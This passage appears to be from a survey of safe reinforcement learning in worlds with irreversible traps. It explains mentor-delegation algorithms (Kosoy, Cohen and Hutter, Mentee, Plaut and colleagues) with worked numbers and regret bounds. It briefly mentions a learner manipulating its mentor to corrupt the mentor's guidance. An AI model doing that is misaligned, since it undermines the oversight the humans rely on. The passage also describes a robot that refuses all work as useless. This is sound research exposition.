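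Suppose he wins with a probability of 60 per cent at even odds and stakes a fraction f of his wealth in every round. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so the logarithm grows on average by

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is largest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2, so he should stake 20 per cent of what he has. The table shows what happens to a starting wealth of 1 over 100 rounds.

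| Stake per round | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 50 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 100% | 0 | 83 million |

Staking everything gives by far the highest expected wealth, but all of it comes from the one case in which the gambler wins 100 times in a row. The probability of that is about one in 10^22, so he is almost certain to be ruined. Expected wealth is misleading here because gains and losses multiply. Plaut and colleagues also use a product of payoffs in their model of catastrophe.

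Kelly's rule depends on knowing the odds. A gambler who thinks he wins 70 per cent of the time will stake 40 per cent of his wealth, and if the true figure is 60 per cent, his wealth will slowly shrink. A learner that is still estimating the odds should therefore stake less than its best guess suggests. Staking half the ideal amount still gives about three quarters of the growth. The rule also assumes that the gambler can make his bets as small as he likes, but some choices, such as a surgeon's decision to operate or a company's decision to release a dangerous virus, cannot be scaled down.

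### Harms without a common currency

A survival budget, like the budget of a conservative bandit, lets past success offset later harm. Suppose a drug trial starts with a budget of 10, adds 1 for each patient cured and subtracts 1 for each patient harmed. If it cures 60 per cent of its patients and harms the rest, then after 1,000 patients it will have harmed about 400 and have a budget of about 210. It could then harm another 200 patients in a row without stopping. No ethics committee would accept that the earlier cures justified these injuries.

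Defenders of measuring ruin and ordinary gains on one scale can answer that people make such comparisons all the time. A government that sets a speed limit accepts some deaths in exchange for faster travel, whether or not it states how it weighs them. Veroutis and Godin's λ at least makes the weight explicit. With λ = 1,000, a 1 per cent risk of ruin is worth taking for any gain above 10, and anyone who finds this unacceptable can argue for a higher λ.

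This is a good answer for frequent and moderate harms, where past experience helps us estimate the loss. It is much weaker for disasters without precedent. Suppose a laboratory experiment is worth 10 and has a one in a million chance of starting a deadly epidemic. The experiment is clearly worthwhile if the epidemic counts as a loss of a million, and clearly not if it counts as a loss of a billion, so the decision depends on a number that nobody can measure. Treating disaster as an infinite loss, as Kelly's rule does, does not solve the problem. Almost every action carries some tiny risk of disaster, so almost every action would be infinitely bad and the rule could not rank them.

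Separate budgets avoid some of these problems. Riou and colleagues describe a family of models called bandits with knapsacks, in which the learner has several budgets and must stop when any of them runs out. A trial could have a budget of ten serious injuries, which cures cannot refill. If one patient in 200 suffers such an injury, the budget lasts for about 2,000 patients. The committee still has to choose the limit, but it no longer has to decide how many cures would offset an injury. But a budget counts only harms that someone recognises as they occur, so it may miss a small loss with permanent effects.

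If even one occurrence of a harm is unacceptable, its budget must be less than one. The learner then cannot find out from its own experience which actions cause the harm, because the first occurrence would exceed the budget.

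## The case for asking a mentor when the possible worlds can be listed

A learner that cannot safely discover a harm by causing it may still be able to learn about it from someone else. Kosoy observes that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the necessary knowledge. That knowledge can be hard to write down as a formal specification, since much of what a surgeon knows, for example, is intuitive. In Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, the learner instead hands individual decisions to a mentor.

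In each round, the learner either acts itself or delegates to the mentor. When it delegates, it observes the mentor's action and the next state. The world is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. It never resets, and it may contain traps.

The learner starts with N hypotheses, one of which must be true, and considers them equally likely. Each hypothesis specifies a possible world, with all its transition probabilities, and how the mentor would behave there. The mentor's choices are therefore evidence about which world the learner is in.

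### What the mentor has to do

The mentor need not be an expert. Kosoy calls a mentor "sane" if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never enters a trap, which here means that it never lowers the best long-run average reward still achievable.
- It takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some number ε.

The first condition allows temporary losses. A mentor who wastes 100 rounds can still be sane, because 100 rounds don't change an average over infinitely many rounds. But an action that lowers every later reward from 0.9 to 0.8 counts as a trap.

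The second condition requires very little skill from the mentor. In a bandit problem with ten actions, no action affects later rounds, so even a mentor who picks at random is sane for any ε below 0.1.

### How the learner decides when to delegate

The algorithm divides time into intervals of equal length and works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, the learner draws one hypothesis according to its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling.
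2. It plans as if this hypothesis were true, using only optimal actions that the mentor would then take with a probability above ε.
3. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses still on its list. If every one of them gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state, the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's action.
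5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the hypothesis it is currently following, it takes any action that passes the check until the interval ends, and delegates if there is none.

The check in step 3 keeps the learner safe as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list. In that case, any action that passes is one the mentor might really take, even if the learner has never seen the mentor take it, and a sane mentor never enters a trap.

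In the two mirrored worlds, where either a or b leads to a trap, one delegation is enough. Suppose the learner draws the hypothesis that a is safe. It plans to take a, but the mentor would never take a under the other hypothesis, so the learner delegates. The mentor takes a, which rules out the other hypothesis. From then on, the learner takes a by itself and loses nothing.

All this depends on the list including the true world. Suppose action a is safe by day but leads to the trap at night, and no hypothesis on the list allows for the difference. After seeing the mentor take a just once during the day, the learner will take it at night without asking.

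Step 5 lets the learner take calculated risks. Without it, the learner would have to delegate whenever even the least likely hypothesis ruled out an action. However, the learner may discard the true hypothesis, with a probability of at most about η(N − 1). With ten hypotheses and η = 0.01, that bound is 9 per cent. Lowering η to 0.001 reduces it to 0.9 per cent, but allows about ten times as many delegations.

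Kosoy bounds the expected number of delegations by measuring the information each one provides. The learner delegates only when hypotheses with substantial probability disagree about what the mentor might do, so the mentor's choice helps to decide between them. On average, each delegation provides information at least proportional to ηε. The learner lacks only ln N units of information at the start, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

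### What a long list costs

Kosoy's guarantee is for a learner that discounts the future, so that a reward n rounds away counts γⁿ times as much as one now. Such a learner effectively plans 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. This number is its horizon, H, which is 10,000 for γ = 0.9999. If H is large enough, the learner's regret, as a share of the largest possible total reward, is at most

C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + K) × (τ + 1) / H]^(1/4)

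where K is the number of actions, τ measures how much a mistake can cost when it does not lead to a trap, and C is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified.

As γ approaches 1, the horizon grows without limit and this share goes to zero slowly, since halving it requires a horizon 16 times as long. With probability approaching 1, the number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4), so the bound allows only about ten times as many when the horizon increases from 10,000 to 100 million rounds.

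The number of hypotheses, N, matters far more. If N doubles, the horizon has to be more than 64 times as long for the same bound. The table shows how long the horizon must be before the bound falls below the total reward and so guarantees anything. The table assumes a favourable case, with two actions, a mentor who almost always acts optimally, τ = 0 and C = 1.

| Hypotheses | Horizon needed for a guarantee under every hypothesis | Horizon needed for a guarantee on average |
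|---|---|---|
| 2 | 133 | 8 |
| 10 | 6.9 million | 690 |
| 100 | 14 trillion | 140,000 |

The two columns differ so much because Kosoy bounds the average regret over all hypotheses, then multiplies by N to cover the worst one. Designers who consider the hypotheses equally likely can rely on the bound for the average. The bounds are also loose, since in the mirrored worlds the learner loses nothing at any horizon. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

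The designers have to choose the horizon in advance, because both η and the length of the intervals depend on it. For a longer horizon, the learner uses a lower η and needs more evidence before ruling anything out.

### Why the learner can outperform its mentor

A learner that delegates every decision does only as well as its mentor, and a sane mentor may be quite bad at the task. In the bandit problem with ten actions, if one action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the random mentor averages 0.1 per round.

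In the comments under *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 forum post, Kosoy gives a small example of how the learner can do better. Of three actions, one leads to a trap, one is harmless but earns nothing, and one earns 1. The learner doesn't know which is which, so it has six hypotheses. Suppose the mentor avoids the trap and tosses a coin to choose between the other two actions, earning 0.5 a round on average.

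With the 2019 algorithm, the learner delegates until the mentor first takes the best action. It then recognises that action by its reward of 1 and repeats it forever. This takes two delegations on average, one of which earns nothing, so the learner loses about 1 over 10,000 rounds. The mentor alone would lose about 5,000. If the mentor took the best action only once in 100 rounds, the learner would need about 100 delegations and lose about 99.

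The mentor only has to show which actions are safe. The learner can find out for itself which of them is best, because mistakes among safe actions do no permanent damage. But if the mentor never takes the best action, the learner may never be able to rule out that that action leads to a trap, which is why the definition of sanity includes ε.

### Earlier versions with stronger assumptions

The 2017 forum post assumed much more about the mentor. Its learner never sees rewards and has to infer from the mentor's choices what is good and what is dangerous. The mentor therefore has to be most likely to choose the optimal action, and its probability of choosing any other action must fall exponentially with the loss that action would cause.

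*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, October 2017) lets the learner observe rewards, so the advisor only has to be sane. But the result covers only finite Markov decision processes, and total regret over n rounds grows as n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 instead of 10,000. For an infinite set of hypotheses that can be numbered one by one, the paper still proves that the share of reward lost goes to zero, but not how fast. The 2019 paper worked out how the bounds depend on N and ε.

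Both forum versions also allow "corrupt" states, in which the mentor's actions are no longer a reliable guide. For example, someone may have sabotaged the channel between the mentor and the learner, or the learner may have manipulated the mentor. The guarantees still hold if the mentor avoids such states. The 2019 theorem requires the mentor to be sane in every state.

The first version also considers a mentor who is uncertain about the world. If the learner trusts the mentor's beliefs to be well calibrated, it eventually does as well as anyone could with those beliefs. Kosoy argues that designers cannot reasonably hope for more, because pairs like the mirrored worlds rule out a guarantee of success in every possible world.

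### Mentors who make mistakes

In a comment on the first version, Tom objected that a mentor who chooses at random will sometimes enter a trap, however good the odds, so regret should grow in proportion to time.

Kosoy replied that the chance is not fixed. The theorem requires the mentor to be more careful when the horizon is longer, and the learner's policy also depends on the horizon. In the example with three actions, the mentor's probability of entering the trap must fall faster than e^(−H^(2/3)) as the horizon H grows. For a horizon of 1,000 rounds, that expression is about one in 10^43. But the mentor needs to take the best action only about 10 per cent more often than the worthless one.

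This answers the mathematical objection, but it doesn't describe human mentors well. A surgeon does not make fewer fatal errors because the patient has longer to live. If a mentor enters a trap once in 1,000 decisions and the learner delegates 100 times, the chance of disaster is about 10 per cent.

The 2019 theorem is even stricter, because it requires that a sane mentor never enter a trap. Suppose the mentor does so with a probability of one in a billion. Under the true hypothesis, the mentor might then take the fatal action, so the true hypothesis no longer rules that action out for the learner. If the learner is following a false hypothesis under which this action is best, and no other hypothesis rules it out, the learner takes it immediately, even though the mentor almost never would.

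Kosoy accepts this point. She thinks the theorem extends easily to a mentor who takes unsafe actions with a probability δ far smaller than ε, but she has worked out the details only for δ = 0. The designers would also have to know δ and ε to get the best bound. A learner that only imitates its mentor can rely on weaker assumptions. Kosoy says she needs stronger ones because she aims for near-optimal performance, which the mentor itself does not achieve.

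Michael Cohen raised a different doubt in the comments on the October version. He suspected that the result covers only worlds without traps, because one step in the appendix assumes that all states are reachable from the starting state. The step assumes this because the analysis can ignore unreachable states. The assumption still allows traps, since it doesn't require the agent to be able to return to the start. In the mirrored worlds, for example, the assumption holds even though the trap is one action away from the start and no action leads out of it.

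### Planning for the worst plausible world

Kosoy's learner needs a finite list of fairly simple worlds. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows the list to be infinite, as long as the worlds can be numbered, and allows the next event in a world to depend on the entire past. Cohen and Hutter's learner considers just enough of the most probable worlds for their total probability to exceed β. It scores each policy by the lowest value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the policy has in any of these worlds. The highest score is the learner's "pessimistic value".

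Suppose the learner in the mirrored worlds is 99 per cent confident that action a is safe. With β = 0.95, it considers only the more likely world and takes a. With β = 0.995, it considers both worlds. Each action then has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner defers to the mentor. The choice of β determines how large a risk the learner ignores.

The learner also defers when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious policy. It draws a possible world and a possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the learner defers. Suppose a third action, c, always earns 0.6, so the pessimistic value is 0.6. If the calculation for the mentor gives 1 and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the learner defers with 20 per cent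 probability and otherwise takes c.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this learner's value eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while its probability of deferring goes to zero. The learner can also do better than the mentor, as in one of their examples, where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 1/2. In the long run, the learner takes the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

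Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic learner never causes such an event by its own action. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any event, such as an explosion, and imagine a twin of the real world that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.
2. As long as the event has not happened, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can make the twin less likely relative to the real world.
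3. If β is close enough to 1, the learner therefore always considers the twin.
4. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The learner picks something else, or defers if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

This reverses the "Try Everything" argument, in which an asymptotically optimal learner has to experiment because any untried plan might lead to an extremely good outcome. Here, the learner holds back because any unprecedented event might lead to disaster.

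The probability that the learner ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the twin world. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 keeps this risk to at most 1 per cent. If w is one in a million, the same limit requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act alone for a long period, which can make the real world and its twin much more probable.

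The event only has to be simple enough for the learner's models to represent. Nobody has to describe it to the learner or be able to recognise it when it happens. The theorem also handles the one-in-a-billion trap better than Kosoy's does. It requires only that nobody has entered the trap so far, not that the mentor could never enter it. The mentor may still enter it when the learner defers.

The same caution applies to good events, so the learner will probably let the mentor be the first to do anything useful. Once the mentor has caused an accident, there is a precedent, so the theorem no longer rules out the learner causing another.

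Cohen and Hutter give no rate at which the learner catches up with its mentor, and they concede that the method is intractable except for very simple sets of worlds. Plaut and colleagues point out that performance guarantees of this kind also do not count earlier errors, because they compare the learner with the mentor from the learner's present situation, even if that situation is a trap.

### Asking when there is something to learn

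Mentee, the learner that Cohen and colleagues proposed as an alternative to asymptotic optimality, instead defers to gain information. It estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's policy if the mentor took over for one round, two rounds and so on, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it acts alone, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs and is not pessimistic.

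The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Eventually it can predict accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor's policy. If its own policy earned less, it would notice and switch. Its value therefore becomes at least as high as the mentor's in time, provided the agent does not become ever more far-sighted.

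Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and others were traps that gave a reward of −30 in every round after the agent entered them. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps.

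The experiment also suggests a way to handle lists that are far too long to go through one by one. Mentee had 15^100 possible mentor policies to consider. It assumed that the mentor's habits in each cell were independent of those in the others, so it could consider each cell separately, with only 15 possibilities per cell. This worked because the real mentor fit Mentee's model.

Mentee's exploration is safe if the mentor is, but Cohen and colleagues do not claim that Mentee is safe when it acts alone. It may generalise badly and enter a trap that it believes is harmless. Kosoy's check and Cohen and Hutter's pessimism address this danger, but Mentee's rule for deferring does not.

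### Trial runs in place of a mentor

A helper can also be useful without knowing what to do. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard and colleagues let the learner specify a policy and request a trial run of it, called a rollout. In the mirrored worlds, a rollout of action *a* would show whether that action leads to the trap.

In a large class of worlds with traps, Maillard and colleagues' algorithm has what they call active regret of order √T after T steps, and it requests only about log T steps of trial runs. For a million steps, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 1,000 and about 14 trial steps. Kosoy's bounds for a horizon of a million give a regret of about 32,000 and 32 delegations, though the two papers measure regret differently. Plaut and colleagues add that Maillard and colleagues' bound depends on a property of the particular world, so it is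 stronger in some worlds than in others.

Trial runs require a place where falling into a trap does no lasting harm, such as an accurate simulator. Kosoy wrote about tasks for which no simulator captures the physical world in full detail. For those tasks, a mentor's judgement may be the only help available.

Plaut and colleagues know of no other earlier work that uses outside help to guarantee low regret on reward in worlds with traps. Kosoy and Maillard both assume a finite number of states, so with enough time the learner could ask for help in every state. The 2025 result of Plaut and colleagues requires neither a finite number of states nor a list of hypotheses. But it guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as its mentor, whereas Kosoy's learner can become nearly optimal with help from a mediocre mentor.

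## The case for asking a mentor when no situation repeats

Kosoy's guarantee covers only worlds with finitely many states, but most real situations never recur exactly. A radiologist who has read 10,000 X-rays will find that the next one differs from all of them, and a driver never meets exactly the same traffic twice. The learner therefore has to judge when an old answer is good enough for a new case.

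In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study a learner whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. Their later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, adds the goal of earning high rewards. Both papers replace Kosoy's list of possible worlds with the assumption that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly right in similar ones.

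### Multiplying the chances of survival

In each round, the learner observes a situation, which n numbers describe, and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. The mentor has a fixed policy and shows the action it prescribes, which the learner then takes. The payoff of a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs:

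μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

Small risks matter far more when payoffs are multiplied across rounds than when they are averaged. A 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe per round means an average loss of only 0.001, but the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is about one in 22,000. An ordinary no-regret guarantee does not protect against this. With ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, Hedge may have a regret of 107. If that regret consisted of a 1.07 per cent risk of catastrophe in every round, the learner's chance of surviving all 10,000 would be less than one in 10^46.

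Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, which means that total regret, not just the average, goes to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. The comparison is between learners with different plans, since risk can only accumulate within a single run. A learner that will run for a billion rounds must be much more careful from the start than one that will run for a million, so that its total risk is smaller.

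The learner never observes the payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets home safely knows that they didn't crash, but not how likely a crash was. Near misses may give a driver a hint, but in this model all the learner's information comes from the mentor's answers. The payoffs therefore cannot influence the learner's behaviour, so one run of the algorithm satisfies the guarantee for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

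The guarantee only makes the learner nearly as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the learner's regret is 1 per cent, the learner's chance is 94 per cent. If the mentor is almost certain to fail eventually, low regret does not protect the learner. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

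### Using an old answer in a new case

The central assumption is local generalization. Let π(x) be the mentor's action in situation x, and x′ another situation. For some number L,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

The left side is the difference in the chance of avoiding catastrophe between doing what the mentor would do now and copying what the mentor did in the other situation. Suppose the mentor judged a 3.0 mm spot on an X-ray to be harmless, and L is 0.05 per millimetre. If the learner judges a 3.1 mm spot the same way, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.005 below what the mentor's would be for that spot.

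Plaut and colleagues consider a case where the risk of cancer jumps at exactly 3 mm. Local generalization then fails if the description records only a spot's size. They answer that a better description would place a spot just under 3 mm far from one just over it, because the two are not medically similar. The n numbers can encode anything about the situation, and the learner doesn't need to know the encoding or L, as long as it can measure how far a new case is from earlier ones.

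Unlike SafeOpt, the learner does not need to know the maximum slope, L, in advance. But L still appears in the regret bound, so someone who does not know it cannot calculate how safe the learner is. The argument also depends heavily on how situations are encoded. Some encoding can always separate cases that need different treatment, but the learner's measure of distance has to reflect that encoding before anyone has identified all those cases.

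### Why a learner that rarely asks can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that if local generalization is the only assumption, any learner either keeps asking the mentor in a fixed share of rounds or, in the worst case, is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The following example has 1,000,000 rounds, a learner that asks 100 times, and L = 1.

1. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. An opponent divides this range into 10,000 equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which action is safe there.
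2. The safe action carries no risk. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises with slope 1 to 0.00005 in the middle, so it averages 0.000025.
3. Since both actions are harmless at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about any other.
4. The learner's 100 questions cover at most 100 sections. In the other 9,900 it has to guess, and it is wrong half the time.
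5. It therefore takes about 495,000 wrong actions, whose risks add up to about 12.4. Its chance of survival is about e^(−12.4), or four in a million.

The mentor is safe in every round, so the learner's regret is almost 1, the highest possible value. Knowing L and the whole sequence of situations in advance would not help the learner.

The right number of sections depends on the number of questions. With a million sections, the wrong action does so little harm that a learner that guesses in every section has an 88 per cent chance of surviving. With 100 sections, the learner could ask once in each and then make no more errors. The proof sets the number of sections to about the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of rounds, which is 10,000 here.

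Asking more often raises the learner's chance of survival only in proportion. Suppose the learner asks in 1 per cent of rounds, 10,000 times in all, and the opponent uses 20,000 sections. The learner then has to guess in about half of all rounds, and its chance of survival is about 4 per cent. That chance stays the same for longer tasks if the learner still asks in 1 per cent of rounds. If the share falls towards zero, as it must for a learner that becomes self-sufficient, its worst-case chance of survival also falls to zero.

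### Making few errors and keeping them small

The opponent wins because the mentor's policy can follow any of 2^10,000 patterns. If the policy belongs to a known and simpler class, the learner can work out most of it from a limited number of answers. The algorithm in Plaut and colleagues' first paper combines Hedge, with candidate policies in the role of advisors, with a check for unfamiliar cases:

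1. In each round, the learner asks the mentor with a small fixed probability. It then lowers the weight of every candidate policy that would have chosen a different action.
2. In the other rounds, it looks at the action that Hedge proposes.
3. It searches its stored cases for the most similar one in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If this case is close enough, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and stores the answer.

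The comparison in step 3 includes only cases that support the proposed action. Suppose Hedge proposes to dismiss a 3.1 mm spot. If the mentor ordered a biopsy for a 3.05 mm spot and has never dismissed anything above 1.2 mm, the learner asks the mentor, even though it has a very similar case on record.

Hedge limits how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the check limits the harm of each disagreement. If the maximum distance in step 4 is r, an error raises the risk of catastrophe by at most L × r, because the mentor took the same action in a case no further away than that. The gap between two products of numbers between 0 and 1 is also at most the sum of the gaps between their factors, provided that no factor of the second product is larger than its counterpart in the first. Together these facts give

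regret ≤ number of errors × L × r

The table shows how this works in one dimension, with L = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Maximum distance | Errors | Total added risk | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1 trillion | 0.00000001 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Over a longer task, the learner makes more errors, but the harm from each one shrinks faster than their number grows. The constants matter in practice. If there are 1,000 candidate policies and one of them is the mentor's, the bound on errors in a million rounds is about 1,400 instead of 100, so the added risk could reach 14 per cent. Over a billion rounds, it is at most 1.4 per cent.

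The learner must also not ask too often. Some of its questions are the random ones from step 1, and others arise when Hedge proposes the wrong action, which is rare. In the rest, Hedge was right but the learner had no close enough precedent. Any two such cases with the same action must be more than r apart, because otherwise the earlier one would have served as a precedent for the later one. Only a limited number of cases that far apart can fit in a limited space.

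The same argument applies to the sum of payoffs, so the learner's total risk also approaches the mentor's. With more than two actions, the learner runs one copy of the algorithm per action to predict whether the mentor would take it, and asks the mentor whenever the copies do not give a clear answer. The bounds then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

### Which policies are simple enough

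Hedge needs a finite list of policies, but many natural classes of policies are infinite. The class of thresholds, for example, contains the rule "order a biopsy if the spot is larger than c" for every possible c. Learning theorists have two ways to measure how hard such a class is to learn.

The VC dimension, introduced by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy to match every possible pattern of yes and no. For thresholds it is 1, because a threshold can give either answer for a single spot, but no threshold prescribes a biopsy for the smaller of two spots and none for the larger. For intervals, where the answer is yes between two limits and no outside them, it is 2.

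The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of errors that an opponent can force on any deterministic learner while some policy in the class still fits all the correct answers. The opponent may choose each situation after seeing the learner's earlier answers. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite. The opponent first presents 0.5 and declares the learner's answer wrong, which places the threshold in one half of the range. The opponent then presents the midpoint of that half and keeps halving the range in this way. The learner is wrong every time, although some threshold always fits the correct answers so far.

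This attack requires the opponent to place each situation exactly. In the smoothed model, the opponent chooses only a probability distribution, and no region may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, a region that covers 1 per cent of the space can have at most a 10 per cent probability. After 20 halvings, the interval the opponent wants to hit covers about a millionth of the range, so each attempt has at most about a one in 100,000 chance of success.

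If the mentor's class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with smoothed inputs, the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues has subconstant regret and asks the mentor in an ever smaller share of rounds. In either case, a finite list of policies approximates the infinite class well enough for Hedge. For thresholds, with the table's maximum distance of 0.0001, about 410,000 policies are enough. Hedge's regret depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 13.

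These are the usual conditions for no-regret learning when errors are harmless. Plaut and colleagues conclude that if a class is learnable without catastrophic risk, it is also learnable with such risk, provided the learner can ask for help. Their result also requires local generalization, so access to a mentor is not enough by itself.

In one respect, learning is easier with a mentor than in the ordinary setting. Plaut and colleagues have a second algorithm that can learn thresholds in one dimension, even against an opponent with perfect precision. It divides the range into short intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval it encounters, and repeats that answer there. When it has used an interval often enough, it splits the interval in half and asks again as needed. For a million rounds, L = 1 and situations between 0 and 1, it can start with intervals of length 1/31,600 and split each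 after 32 uses. Its regret is then at most 0.4 per cent, and it asks in at most 16 per cent of rounds. The halving attack fails because the errors it forces are closer and closer to the threshold, where local generalization makes them almost harmless. It is still unknown whether every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable against such an opponent.

### When a single error is fatal

Without local generalization, even very simple classes cannot be learned safely. Plaut and colleagues prove this for the class of intervals, with situations drawn uniformly at random. In their example, the mentor takes action 1 in one of 10,000 sections, unknown to the learner, and action 0 everywhere else. Any action that differs from the mentor's is immediately fatal.

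A learner that asks 100 times in a million rounds has a 1 per cent chance of asking in the secret section. Suppose it doesn't ask there. The secret section comes up about 100 times, and if the learner always takes action 0 when it doesn't ask, it dies the first time. If it ever tries action 1 in a section it has not asked about, it has about a one in 9,900 chance of being right. Its overall chance of survival is therefore about 1 per cent, while the mentor's is 100 per cent. As in the earlier proof, the opponent can use more sections against a learner that asks more often.

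Local generalization makes the same class learnable with the same random situations. The policies are no simpler than before, but an error close to one of the mentor's precedents can no longer be fatal. So the assumption excludes worlds in which two situations look almost identical but the right action in one is deadly in the other. The real world may contain such cases, since some poisonous mushrooms look almost identical to edible ones.

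The authors expect that any replacement would also have to be a substantial assumption, and mention Bayesian inference as a candidate. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a Bayesian learner that defers to a mentor when its own expected value falls to a set threshold.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards

A surgical robot that refuses to operate never harms anyone, but it is useless. The first paper left open whether a learner could also earn high rewards in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues show that it can in worlds with infinitely many states. They use three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

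The first reduction starts with an ordinary learner that sees the right answer after every round. The new learner asks the mentor in an average of k out of T rounds, chosen at random, and learns from those alone. Its regret is at most T/k times what the ordinary learner would have over k rounds. If k is 31,600 and T is a million, T/k is about 32. The usual regret of order √T would be too large for the later steps, so Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is in the known class. The ordinary learner's number of errors then grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds.

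The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar cases. It works with any learner that meets the conditions of the first problem, whereas the earlier paper's proof applied only to one version of Hedge. In one dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 32 errors in a million rounds. With L = 1 and a maximum distance of 0.001, the total added risk is about 3 per cent.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Regret now compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so it is a form of policy regret. Plaut and colleagues split it into two parts:

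- Action-based regret is what the learner loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states that the learner itself visits.
- State-based regret is what it loses because the mentor would have reached better states.

For a learner that has ended up in hell, the whole loss is state-based, which is the part that standard regret leaves out.

To limit state-based regret, the proof uses the fact that the safety guarantee holds for all suitable payoff functions at once. For each round, we can pick any set of states and define "survival" as reaching that set in the next round. This is a valid payoff function if the transitions satisfy local generalization, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar state changes the probability of reaching any set by at most L times the distance between the two states. If the sum of the learner's added risks is at most R, then in any round the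 probability that the learner is in a given set of states is at most R below the probability that the mentor would be there.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in different states reduces the expected reward by at most R per round, or TR in total. If rewards also satisfy local generalization, action-based regret adds at most R, which gives

regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × R

With R = 0.03 and a million rounds, the learner earns at most about 30,000 less than its mentor, which is an average regret of 0.03 per round. R goes to zero as T grows, so average regret does too. The argument works because the guarantee also covers the "catastrophe" of not being where the mentor would have been. It would fail for a learner that was safe only in the everyday sense, like the robot that refuses to operate.

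If rewards do not satisfy local generalization, the bound on action-based regret is the number of errors instead of R. This hardly changes the result, because the learner makes only about 32 errors and each loses at most 1 in immediate reward. The assumption about transitions is still essential, since a bad transition can affect every later round.

### How the number of questions grows with the number of dimensions

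In the later paper, both the number of questions and the regret in reward are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions. Both are therefore no-regret guarantees in the formal sense, but for large n they are very weak. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions (n) | Share of 1,000,000 rounds with a question | Rounds needed to reduce the share to 10% |
|---|---|---|
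| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

The same percentages apply to the bound on regret per round. In ten dimensions, the learner may therefore ask for help in half of all rounds and still earn 0.53 less per round than its mentor, out of a possible 1.

The cause is the "curse of dimension". To have a precedent within about 0.1 of every point, the learner needs about ten precedents on a line of length 1, about 100 in a square, and about ten billion in a ten-dimensional cube. A learner that can only compare distances has to fill the space with precedents before it can stop asking the mentor.

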